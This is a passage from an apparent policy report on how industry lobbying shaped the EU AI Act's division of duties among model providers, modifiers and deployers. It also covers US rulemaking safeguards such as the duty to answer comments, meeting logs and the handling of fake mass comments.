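The Act calls a developer a "provider" and treats providers of models separately from providers of systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A system is the finished product that people use, often with such a model inside it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a model provider must keep technical documentation for the regulator. It must also tell the companies that build on its model enough about the model's capabilities and limitations for them to meet their own obligations. Providers of the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point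 operations, or individual calculations).

System providers have their heaviest duties when a product is "high-risk", a category that includes recruitment software. They must manage its risks, test and document it, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs and assign competent people to oversee it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore take on a provider's duties.

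In an interview of the kind HireVue scores, the company that made the language model is the model provider, HireVue is the system provider and the employer is the deployer. The transcription company's role is less clear. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a working paper by the Commission department that supervises these models, gives speech transcription as an example of a task too narrow to make a model general-purpose. The transcription company would therefore have no duties as a model provider, although its component is the one most likely to fail a deaf applicant. For such components, the AI Act relies on the supplier and the company that sells the high-risk system to negotiate the terms of a written agreement.

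### Submissions while the Act was negotiated

The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted systems by intended use, so a model without a particular use was hard to classify. Member governments began writing rules for such models in 2022. In a paper on the draft sent to EU officials that September, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation.

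The final Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk, as OpenAI had wanted, but it gives their makers duties that a law based purely on use would not have. The paper shows what OpenAI wanted, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI caused the result, since governments were also pressing for lighter rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Companies may have influenced those governments as well. Birhane and colleagues point to Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French model developer Mistral.

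In EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, GitHub, Hugging Face and four other organisations asked for proportional requirements that treated open-source development separately. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* proposed that the Act cover only models that met certain criteria for capability and versatility, while keeping strong oversight for commercial releases.

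The Act as adopted resembles both requests. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model depends on generality, and it exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties unless the model poses systemic risk. One such duty is giving documentation to companies that build on the model. The Commission reasons that an open model's published weights and usage information already make it transparent.

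Academic research on these submissions mostly concerns general attitudes. In *AI regulation in the European Union* (2024), Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith analysed responses to the Commission's public consultations on AI. All types of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported some regulation. Businesses worried less than other groups about AI's harms and preferred looser rules, and this gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

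Those findings make it unlikely that the typical company wanted no law. They are weak evidence of how companies wanted duties divided, because the responses came before lawmakers had added rules for general-purpose models, and because a company can favour strict regulation while wanting others to bear the duties.

### The 2025 consultation on modifiers

The Act did not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. On 22 April 2025 the AI Office proposed that a modifier would count as a provider if its changes used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the amount at which the Office then presumed that a model was general-purpose. For models with systemic risk, the proposed threshold was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The public had a month to comment.

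A second test covered companies that modified a model just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the original training and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier would take on all the duties for systemic risk. The AI Office explained that the modifier had to assess the risks of such a model because the original provider would never have done so.

The software trade association BSA (2025) called the compute thresholds arbitrary and said those who modify a model should become providers only if they significantly increase its core capabilities and risks. It gave the example of a company that adapts a model to filter emails. In *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules* (2025), AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, asked the Commission to treat fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) as "a business-as-usual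 Deployer activity". It also complained that model providers often don't disclose how much compute they used. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, doubted that companies could get the compute figures they would need.

Microsoft made more detailed requests in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The consultation closed on 22 May, but Microsoft sent this paper to the German economics ministry on 23 June, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in Germany's public lobbying register. In the entry, Microsoft describes its aim as a sensible division of responsibility among model providers, system providers and users. The Commission has said it also drew on member states' feedback when writing the guidelines, so a company could still reach the Commission through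 a national ministry after the deadline. The register does not show whether the ministry passed anything on.

The European Commission (2025) published its final guidelines on 18 July. The threshold for modifiers is now a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

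| Request | Who made it | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the test that adds the two amounts of compute together | Microsoft | No such test for modifiers |
| Raise the systemic-risk line from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Microsoft | Still 10²⁵ |
| Let a platform and a model provider agree by contract which of them is the provider | Microsoft | No such option; the role follows who developed the model and put it on the market |
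| Count modifiers as providers only if they significantly increase capabilities and risks | BSA | A "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with compute as an indication |
| Treat fine-tuning as ordinary deployer activity | AFME | No general exemption, but a much higher threshold |
| Exempt services that one company provides to another in its group | AFME | Internal use still counts if it is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights |

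The removal of the combined test is the best evidence of influence. Microsoft had objected that a tiny change to a model just under the threshold could make a small company responsible for systemic risk, and that companies might avoid minor safety fixes to stay below it. The next text omitted the test, but the Commission did not explain why, and others may have objected too. BSA's influence is more doubtful, because the April paper already said that only significant modifications should count.

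None of these three organisations asked for the change that helped modifiers most, a threshold relative to the original model. The Commission explained that a given modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a relative threshold treats large and small models equally. It also expected few modifiers to meet the threshold for now.

The Commission also relaxed the rules for original providers. In the April paper, a large enough change by the original provider also created a distinct model with its own documents. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) noted that this rule seemed to have been dropped, and *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the compute threshold now applies only to downstream companies. The original provider has to keep one set of documents up to date throughout the model's life.

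A less conspicuous change can shift the entire role of model provider to a downstream company. Under the April paper, a developer that supplied its model outside the EU remained the provider if a customer put the model into a product sold in Europe. Under the final guidelines, the developer can avoid this role by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If a Berlin start-up builds such a model into its product anyway, the start-up becomes the provider and must document a model it did not train. It seems fair not to bind a developer that stayed out of the market, but the start-up may be unable to get the information it needs.

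Deployers did better on open-source licences. AFME, which represents banks that use the models, objected that some companies call their models open while restricting what customers may do with them. Microsoft, a rival developer, made a similar argument and named the licence for Meta's Llama 4 as one that should not qualify. The final guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Companies that release models under such licences, including Meta, must therefore still provide documentation to the companies that build on them.

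### Fine-tuning just below and just above the threshold

The AI Office's paper estimates training compute as 6 times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. By this formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³.

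If a recruitment software company retrains all of the model's parameters on its own text, each token takes as much compute as it did in the original training. The company therefore becomes a provider at 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. Under April's version, it would have become one at about 62.5 billion tokens.

| New training text | Compute used (FLOP) | April 2025 paper | Final guidelines |
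|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²¹ | Provider | Not a provider |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | Provider | Provider only if it can't know or estimate the original compute |
| 4.9 trillion tokens | 2.35 × 10²³ | Provider | Provider only if it can't know or estimate the original compute |
| 5.1 trillion tokens | 2.45 × 10²³ | Provider | Provider |

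The first row is closest to ordinary practice. If HireVue's 1.5 million interview transcripts had 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 3 billion tokens. A company like that is far below either threshold.

At 5.1 trillion tokens, the company must document its changes, but not the original model, for the regulator and its customers. It must also apply a copyright policy to the new data and publish a summary of that data. At 4.9 trillion, it has none of these duties, although the two models would probably behave almost identically. In either case, if the company sells the result as hiring software, it is the provider of a high-risk system, so most of its responsibility comes from the product it sells and very little from the training threshold.

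The two middle rows depend on what the original developer discloses. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, its threshold drops from 2.4 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 700 billion tokens. A customer can therefore become a provider because the developer did not disclose its compute. Microsoft pointed out that the draft code of practice required developers to disclose this figure to the authorities but not to downstream companies. It cited this as a reason to reject the combined test, although requiring disclosure to customers would also have solved the problem.

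Responsibility may also depend on who controls the model's weights. The guidelines suggest that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the party that controls the weights may count as the modifier. If so, the recruitment company could train on the same data and have no obligations as a modifier, because the developer would be responsible.

Dropping the test leaves a gap near the systemic-risk threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a customer adds 1.1 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵. Under the April test, the customer would have had to assess the systemic risks. Now its share of the compute is well under a third, so it is not a provider, while the original developer stayed below the threshold. Apparently neither has to assess the result unless the Commission designates the model on its own initiative. Compute is also a poor measure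 of some risks, since a little retraining can weaken a model's safeguards.

### The code of practice

The Act sets obligations for model providers, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from more than 1,000 participants and revised it after each round of feedback. Providers that don't sign the code must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other way.

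Because the code is voluntary, companies could threaten not to sign it. In May 2025, EuroISPA, the association of European internet providers, joined BSA, CCIA Europe and other groups in warning that the code would "deter participation" unless the drafters changed it (EuroISPA, 2025). They also wanted enough time to comply. Meta refused to sign the final version, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

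Companies and their critics both complained about the outcome. CCIA (2025) said the copyright section had become worse in the final version, with new requirements on complaints and search engines that it considered outside the Act. Birhane and colleagues, citing a commentary by other researchers, say the drafters diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. These accounts can all be accurate, because copyright and human rights are separate parts of the code.

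Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft of the code, is more relevant to the division of duties. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, was concerned that weaker transparency requirements would hurt smaller organisations, including developers. If the code lets a model provider withhold information, a small company building on the model must find it out for itself or do without it.

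### More time under the Digital Omnibus

Industry also asked for a simpler Act and a later start. In *Digital simplification package* (June 2025), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE made recommendations for a planned package of amendments. A month later, CCIA said that companies needed more time because key guidance on general-purpose models was still missing.

The rules for model providers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, but the Commission promised that for the first year it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It could impose fines from 2 August 2026. In April 2026 it was still taking comments on a draft of how it would evaluate models and conduct cases that might lead to fines, and CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) asked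 for significant improvements.

Companies further down the chain received the larger delay. In its proposal for the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission noted that most rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first of those dates, and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

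Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically adopted industry's call to simplify the Act. Companies asked for relief and got it, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were also late, which would have been a reason to wait even without lobbying.

Companies in the chain currently face different timetables under the AI Act. The maker of a language model must already document it for a company that sells interview scoring, but neither that company nor the employer has high-risk duties until December 2027. A European applicant whose answers the software misinterprets can still rely on privacy and equality law. The employer is the party closest to her but has the fewest duties under the Act, and the existing documentation does not reach the employer.

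### What a count of news stories can show

Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news stories. The first of their three search periods, October 2023 to February 2024, covers the Act's final negotiations. They narrowed 24,629 search results by source, headline and relevance to 181 Reuters stories, then sampled 75 of these, including 26 from the first period. They found no capture in 11 of the 75. The other 25 of the 100 stories came from the researchers' own collection.

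Coding news stories in this way can show which tactics reporters describe and which arguments accompany them. The most frequent argument, in 16 of the 100 stories, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Stories in which governments adopted industry's framing often also included appeals to competitiveness. The terms "simplification" and "regulatory burden" appear in the stories about red tape, so the study helps explain the language surrounding the Omnibus.

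The study by Birhane and colleagues can't show how common capture is, because they searched for stories about policy, companies and summits. The Reuters stories from early 2025 contained about three instances each, up from about two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more aggressive, or reporters may have written more about them. The study also can't link a tactic to a change in a legal text, as Birhane and colleagues say. Their Reuters search ended in March 2025, a month before the AI Office published its threshold for modifiers. Even a later search would probably have missed the removal of the combined test, which few general reporters would consider news. Comparing drafts with letters finds such changes but misses the private meetings and job moves that reporters uncover.

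### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties and fines, but it doesn't decide who compensates an injured person. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The company could then have tried to disprove this. Claimants could have used both rules against providers and deployers. The rules would have helped someone like the rejected job applicant, who otherwise has to prove carelessness with evidence that the companies hold.

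In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement among lawmakers. Industry opponents had argued that the directive would add legal uncertainty and duplicate the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. The Commission had argued that the proposal would also help businesses, because differing national rules would raise costs for companies selling across borders, especially small ones.

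The argument about duplication holds for some harms. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the revised product liability rules, under which a patient injured by defective diagnostic software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. But those rules cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination or a lost job opportunity, so the rejected applicant would still depend on national law.

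Jahangir and Benifei discussed this gap in 2026. Companies that develop models and those that deploy them have different interests in reviving the directive. Easier access to evidence would expose both to more claims, but deployers could also gain if the disclosed records showed that the fault lay in the model.

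## Safeguards that put influence on the record

The European Commission gave no reason when it dropped its combined compute test for modified AI models in July 2025, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether Microsoft's objection persuaded it. A US agency that made a comparable change to a binding rule would normally have to explain it, and a court could send the rule back if it didn't. Several procedures, including this duty to explain, require officials or lobbyists to leave a written record, and each works better for some routes of influence than for others.

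### The duty to answer significant comments

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments and to publish a short statement of a rule's basis and purpose, but it doesn't mention replies. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how judges added a duty to reply. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that an agency could not leave vital questions from commenters "completely unanswered". For decades courts treated a missing reply as a sign of bad reasoning. In 2015, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court described answering significant comments as a requirement of the Act itself.

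A comment usually counts as significant if it is relevant and accepting it would mean changing the rule. Agencies don't have to answer points that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. They also don't have to have a person read every copy of a form letter.

The duty to respond to comments mainly affects influence that comes from information. A disability organisation may never have met an official, but if it shows with data that employers can't test a speech model they only rent, the agency has to address the point. The case that this improves rules rests mostly on argument, though. Levin draws on legal scholars who reason that officials decide better when they must consider alternatives and justify their choice. Love finds that agencies often cite comments in order to reject them, which suggests a limit to what the duty achieves.

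Judges also disagree about which comments an agency must answer. The New York Land Conservancy warned the US Treasury that a tax rule might discourage people from donating conservation rights over their land. One appeals court found the Treasury's reply too cursory, but another held that the comment needed no reply because it did not make the problem clear.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a plan to cut pollution that drifts across state borders because the majority found that the EPA had probably failed to answer an objection to it. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but legal disputes had since removed about half of them, and the objection was that a smaller plan might not be worth its cost. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, found only one comment in a voluminous record that had raised the objection, and thought even that one was ambiguous.

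### Pierce's objection

The law professor Richard Pierce argues that the duty helps the wrong people. In *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (2015), he names four sources of bias towards regulated firms, three of them created by judges.

Courts require agencies to answer well-supported criticism, which gives firms a reason to send long letters full of data. An agency can avoid the work of answering them, and the legal risk, by giving the firms what they want. If it puts the concession in the draft, it avoids the argument too. Courts also require the draft to foreshadow the final rule, so agencies settle the main questions before publishing the draft, and private meetings held before then matter more than the comment period. A firm that must pay to comply can sue, but people who would have benefited from a stricter rule often can't, because judges find their injury too general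 or too uncertain.

The fourth source, unequal stakes, predates any court decision. Pierce imagines a rule that would bring $3 billion in benefits to 300 million people and cost ten firms a total of $1 billion. Each person has $10 at stake and will sensibly ignore the docket, while each firm has $100 million at stake and could spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants.

The same arithmetic applies between companies. In the earlier illustration of interview-scoring software, an accuracy test would cost either the developer $200,000 or each of 500 employers $20,000. The employers have fifty times as much at stake in total, but no single employer would rationally spend more than $20,000 on a letter, a tenth of what the developer could justify.

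The objection takes its figures from the studies of the Volcker Rule and the EPA's air-toxics rules described earlier. Officials held 450 meetings before proposing the Volcker Rule, nearly all with the financial industry, and 83 per cent of the changes the EPA made after receiving comments weakened its draft. In an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, Pierce also blamed the procedure for adding years to major decisions. His counterexample was a US steamboat commission that issued safety rules between 1852 and 1855, without mandatory procedures or judicial review, and cut explosions by more than 80 per cent.

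These data show a lopsided process, but not that the duty to respond made it lopsided. Courts could review all of the EPA and banking rules, so there is no comparison group of rules without possible court review. The steamboat case shows speed, but not whom the commission listened to. The claim that a proposal must be nearly final also fits poorly with Fan and Yao's finding that the EPA revised about half of its draft obligations.

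Pierce also raised the possibility that officials start out favouring strict rules and knowing little about what they cost, in which case a process tilted towards firms could correct the error. He had no evidence either way and called for research.

### How far Levin's account answers it

Levin accepts much of the complaint. He cites Wagner's argument that well-funded groups can bombard an agency, and agrees that the duty slows rulemaking and sometimes produces bad results, as critics say it did in *Ohio v. EPA*. He still thinks these drawbacks are tolerable, for two reasons relevant to Pierce's argument.

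Agencies have to answer only significant comments. If an agency can ignore a point buried on page 212, a firm gains less by writing 300 pages. The alternatives to answering comments look worse. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2011 would have made agencies discuss a fixed list of considerations in every rule, including many that nobody cared about. Comments at least direct the agency's effort to points that somebody thinks matter.

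Levin also describes broader access to the courts than Wagner does. He writes that a plaintiff need not have commented, and that it is generally enough for somebody to have raised the issue. A charity with no speech scientist could therefore rely on a university's objection, but it would still need a concrete injury of its own. The Supreme Court has held that losing a procedural right is not enough by itself, and having a comment ignored probably isn't either.

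Limiting the duty to significant comments protects an agency less than it seems to, because officials can't tell beforehand which comments a court will find significant, as the conservation case shows. A cautious agency answers nearly everything, so Pierce is probably right that the duty rewards long comments, at least in rules that a firm is likely to challenge. Abolishing the duty would not help the people he worries about, though, because firms would go on making their case in private meetings, where those people were barely present.

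### Logs of meetings

Researchers could count those meetings only because agencies had recorded them. No general law requires agencies to log their contacts before a proposal, and practice varies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has one of the stricter systems. Anyone who lobbies its staff in person or by phone about an open rule must usually file a summary within two business days. The summary lists who attended and what they argued, and rivals can reply to it.

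Under a 1993 executive order, OIRA, the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules, publishes the date, subject and participants of its meetings with outsiders, along with documents they hand over. In February 2025 President Trump extended the review to most independent agencies, such as the SEC, so these records should now cover more of the government.

Meeting logs have been most useful to researchers, who used them for the findings on air pollution, the Volcker Rule and OIRA. Nobody has shown that publishing the logs changed who got a meeting. They also start late. OIRA's log begins when an agency formally submits a draft, which staff may already have discussed informally for months. An entry that reads "AI rule, trade association, 30 minutes" doesn't show that the visitors asked to change "developer" to "deployer".

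### Marked-up drafts

Comparing drafts of a rule can reveal a change as small as one noun. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires an agency that has published a rule to identify the substantive changes made since the draft it sent to OIRA, and which of them OIRA suggested. For many EPA rules, the Clean Air Act also requires the drafts and the written exchanges with other agencies to be placed in the docket.

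In the invented case described earlier, none of the four research methods could detect that a White House reviewer had moved the testing duty to employers. A marked-up draft would have shown the change immediately. Haeder and Yackee could measure such changes in their study of OIRA lobbying only because they had the before-and-after texts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, reported in 2009 that agencies documented OIRA's changes differently and did not always make clear who had suggested them. The order covers only what OIRA suggested, so a change that agency staff made after a lobbyist's call appears to be the agency's own idea. Officials can also avoid a written record by agreeing on a change over the phone before the agency submits the draft. Requiring agencies to attribute every edit might lead officials to settle more changes by phone.

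### Who paid for the letter

US agencies generally don't require commenters to disclose who funded a letter. By contrast, the Supreme Court requires outsiders who file briefs in its cases to state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and who else paid for it.

Bertrand and colleagues' work on corporate donations shows why disclosing funding could matter for comment letters. Disclosure would let an official who reads matching letters from a company and a non-profit it funds decide how much weight to give their agreement. No study has tested whether officials weigh funded letters differently.

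In 2013, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration asked people commenting on its silica dust rule to disclose who had funded any research they submitted. Several senators protested that the request might discourage comments, and the agency stressed that disclosure was voluntary.

A company can get around such a disclosure rule by giving a think tank general support instead of paying for a particular letter, or by routing the money through an association. Disclosure can also make officials dismiss good evidence. An AI developer has usually paid for every test of its own model, and a regulator that discounted those results would have almost no evidence.

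### A second round, and the logical outgrowth test

Publishing a revised draft for comment lets everyone see how the first letters changed the proposal. It is the best remedy for the long technical submission that arrives on the last day, because opponents can answer it. But a second round takes time, and it gives the commenters with the most resources another chance to ask for more.

Federal agencies must hold a second round of public comment when the final rule would not be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Labor Department had proposed extending wage protections to certain home-care workers, then decided against it. The Supreme Court accepted this because the public could foresee that a department considering a proposal might drop it.

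The doctrine protects deployers from receiving a duty by surprise, but offers them little when a developer's duty is dropped and they end up doing the work anyway. If an agency proposes that developers must document their models, deployers should expect that the final rule may drop the duty. If they want to keep it, they have to write in its defence even though the draft already contains it. If the agency instead transfers the duty to deployers, they can argue that the draft gave them no warning. Courts have generally not let agencies count another commenter's letter as that warning.

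Pierce's complaint applies here too. An agency that fears having to start again has a reason to settle everything with the interested firms first and then change as little as possible. It can reduce that risk with little extra work by publishing several options and asking the public to choose, as Colorado did.

### False and machine-written comments

Online filing has made comments nearly free to send. Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, notes that 42 rules from 1996 drew an average of 33 comments each. In 2017 the FCC received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic.

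The New York Attorney General reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments filed in the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality proceeding were fake. The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of them. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but several copied names and addresses from old lists or made up the consent. Three of the contractors paid $4.4 million in penalties. The office found no proof that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, though they had ignored warning signs. A 19-year-old college student had also used software to file 7.7 million comments for net neutrality under invented names.

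Agencies decide on the record and don't count votes, so the fake comments should have had little legal effect. The campaign's organisers had a political aim, to give the FCC's chairman large numbers to cite. Corcoran (2023) considered fraudulent comments fairly uncommon, easy for agencies to spot, and otherwise harmless to their decisions.

That was easier to believe when fake comments came as identical paragraphs. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted seven to five against rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that a consultant had sent them through CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the people named as senders, at least three said they knew nothing about the messages. The sample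 is far too small to estimate how many comments were false, and board members may have had other reasons for their votes. But most of them were local elected officials, who have more reason than a federal rule-writer to care how many people object.

Agencies can defend against fake comments by blocking automated filing, emailing a sample of senders, and letting people remove comments filed in their names. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021. The federal portal still accepts anonymous comments, but a strict identity check would deter workers who fear their employer.

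Identity checks also miss the harder case of a real company using AI to write a long and technically plausible letter. Nothing about it is false, and the agency must answer its significant points. Agencies can also use software to group comments by theme. Corcoran expects this to make them faster and more accurate, but warns that it may reduce an unusual argument to a category. He wants agencies to disclose the method so that others can check it. For an AI rule, the software might come from a company with an interest in the outcome.

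### Registers and the Ombudsman in the European Union

The EU has no general duty to answer comments, so it relies more on recording who lobbies. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission share a Transparency Register that lists organisations, their clients, the laws they track and their estimated spending. Organisations have to register before they can meet commissioners and senior officials, and the Commission publishes those meetings. Since January 2025 it has extended that practice to lower-level managers, who often handle the drafting.

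The German register is more detailed because lobbyists must also upload important position papers, such as the one Microsoft sent to the economics ministry. Neither register shows what happens to a paper afterwards, and companies estimate their own spending.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, can examine whether the Commission consulted properly. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, including one to cut companies' sustainability reporting. The Commission had departed from its own guidelines on consultation and assessment without adequately justifying the urgency. The finding is relevant to AI because the Digital Omnibus is part of the same drive to simplify EU law quickly. But the Ombudsman can't annul a law or order a new consultation, so the Commission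 can accept the criticism and still keep the text.

### Rules made without inviting letters

The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip public comment for good cause, when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies mostly use this exception for emergencies, often by issuing an interim final rule that takes effect at once and inviting comments afterwards.

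The Trump administration has tried to widen the good-cause exception. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to repeal rules that conflict with recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to do so without notice and comment where the exception allows. The administration reasoned that nobody benefits from keeping an unlawful rule and that comments can't make it lawful. A few weeks earlier HHS had abandoned its 1971 policy of taking comments on rules about grants and benefits, which the Act exempts. In May 2025 the Energy Department issued a batch of "direct final" rules, which take effect unless someone files a significant objection. It received objections and postponed several of the rules.

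Skipping the comment period saves months, and by Pierce's reasoning it removes the advantage of those who write the longest letters. But the meetings before a proposal would still take place. If firms made up 93 per cent of the contacts before the Volcker proposal, a process without comments would have been more one-sided than the one Pierce criticised. Officials would also lose what they learn from the letters. HHS took comments on HTI-5, and the final rule kept 20 criteria that the draft would have removed.

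Comments taken after a rule is issued are a weaker safeguard than comments taken before. In a sample of major rules issued without a proposal, the GAO found in 2012 that agencies had asked for comments afterwards on 77 and never followed up on 26 of those. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule. Hickman and Thomson, two legal scholars whom Levin discusses, argue that agencies grow attached to a text once it is in force. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a final rule in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020) that had gone through comment only after an interim version took effect.

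Levin largely defends that result because he thinks a court can do little more once the agency has read and answered the letters. He would have judges enforce the agency's duty to respond to comments sent after an interim rule is issued, and suspend the rule early if the agency had no good cause to issue it before taking comments. If an agency used an interim rule to end a developer's duty to document its model, hospitals could comment afterwards, but unless a court intervened they would already have lost the documents.

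### Two safeguards and one definition in Colorado

Colorado's choice between two meanings of "materially influence" shows how a second round of comments and a duty to answer them would work for a single change in wording. The change determines which employers must give applicants an explanation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Status in the rulemaking record |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | CCIA asks for a test based on human authority; consumer groups warn against "rubber stamp" review | Online, and "may be added" |
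| 11 August | The state prints two standards and asks which to adopt | Part of the formal notice |
| 4 September | The Chamber and SIFMA ask for Standard 2 | Added |
| 6 October | An interim draft adopts Standard 2 with changes | Circulated for a second round |
| 26 October | The Chamber asks for a narrower trigger; consumer groups object that deployers can avoid responsibility | Added |

The first row is a weak point. Colorado posted informal letters online but did not promise to put them in the official record, according to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). Those letters mattered. AFSA, a lenders' association, commented in July and later thanked the Attorney General's department for the "engagement reflected in this draft" in its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026).

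The second round served its purpose by giving commenters a single definition of "de minimis factor" to respond to. The August text had left the term out of its definitions and offered two versions in the notice, while the October draft defined it. After winning Standard 2, the Chamber pressed for more. Its letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asked the state to remove the presumption that a score influenced any decision that agrees with it, and to confirm that the rules do not cover tools applying preset human criteria, such as "if-then" cut-offs. EPIC and its allies could comment on the same text and testify, but they had only 20 days and no later round in which to answer the Chamber's letter of 26 October.

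The federal doctrine on notice does not bind Colorado, but it is a useful test of whether the state should seek more comments before agreeing to either request. The state could probably remove the presumption, which appeared word for word in both August options, without seeking more comments, because under the reasoning of the home-care case a department may always drop what it proposed. The consumer groups would then get no further say. A blanket exclusion for cut-off tools would be harder to defend without another round of comments, because both August options presumed influence when an output "sets a threshold". An employer that automatically rejects every applicant who scores below 60 might claim the exclusion, and nobody reading the August notice would have expected that.

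The Act covers software whose output is more than a de minimis factor. Standard 1 defined "de minimis" as trifling or trivial, close to its ordinary meaning, while Standard 2 excuses any factor that is not "substantial". A duty to answer comments, as under the federal approach, would require the department to explain why the Act allows the looser reading and to respond to the groups' point that a person with formal authority can still approve whatever the software recommends. Saying that it had considered all comments would not be enough.

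The department could answer thoroughly and still keep Standard 2. It also would not have to name anyone, since Levin notes that agencies often reply to an issue without identifying who raised it. Readers would learn why the state thinks a manager's ten-minute review of a CV can outweigh a score, but they might not learn which letter, if any, persuaded the state.

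## Safeguards that widen participation and agency expertise

Even if Colorado fully explains why it chose Standard 2, it can address only the arguments that somebody made. A meeting log lists the trade association that came, but not the disability organisation that never heard about the rule. Readers of a marked-up draft can see that "developer" became "deployer", but they cannot tell whether deployers can do the work. Other remedies try to bring in people who would not otherwise comment, or to give officials knowledge they would otherwise have to get from the companies.

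### What large numbers of letters achieve

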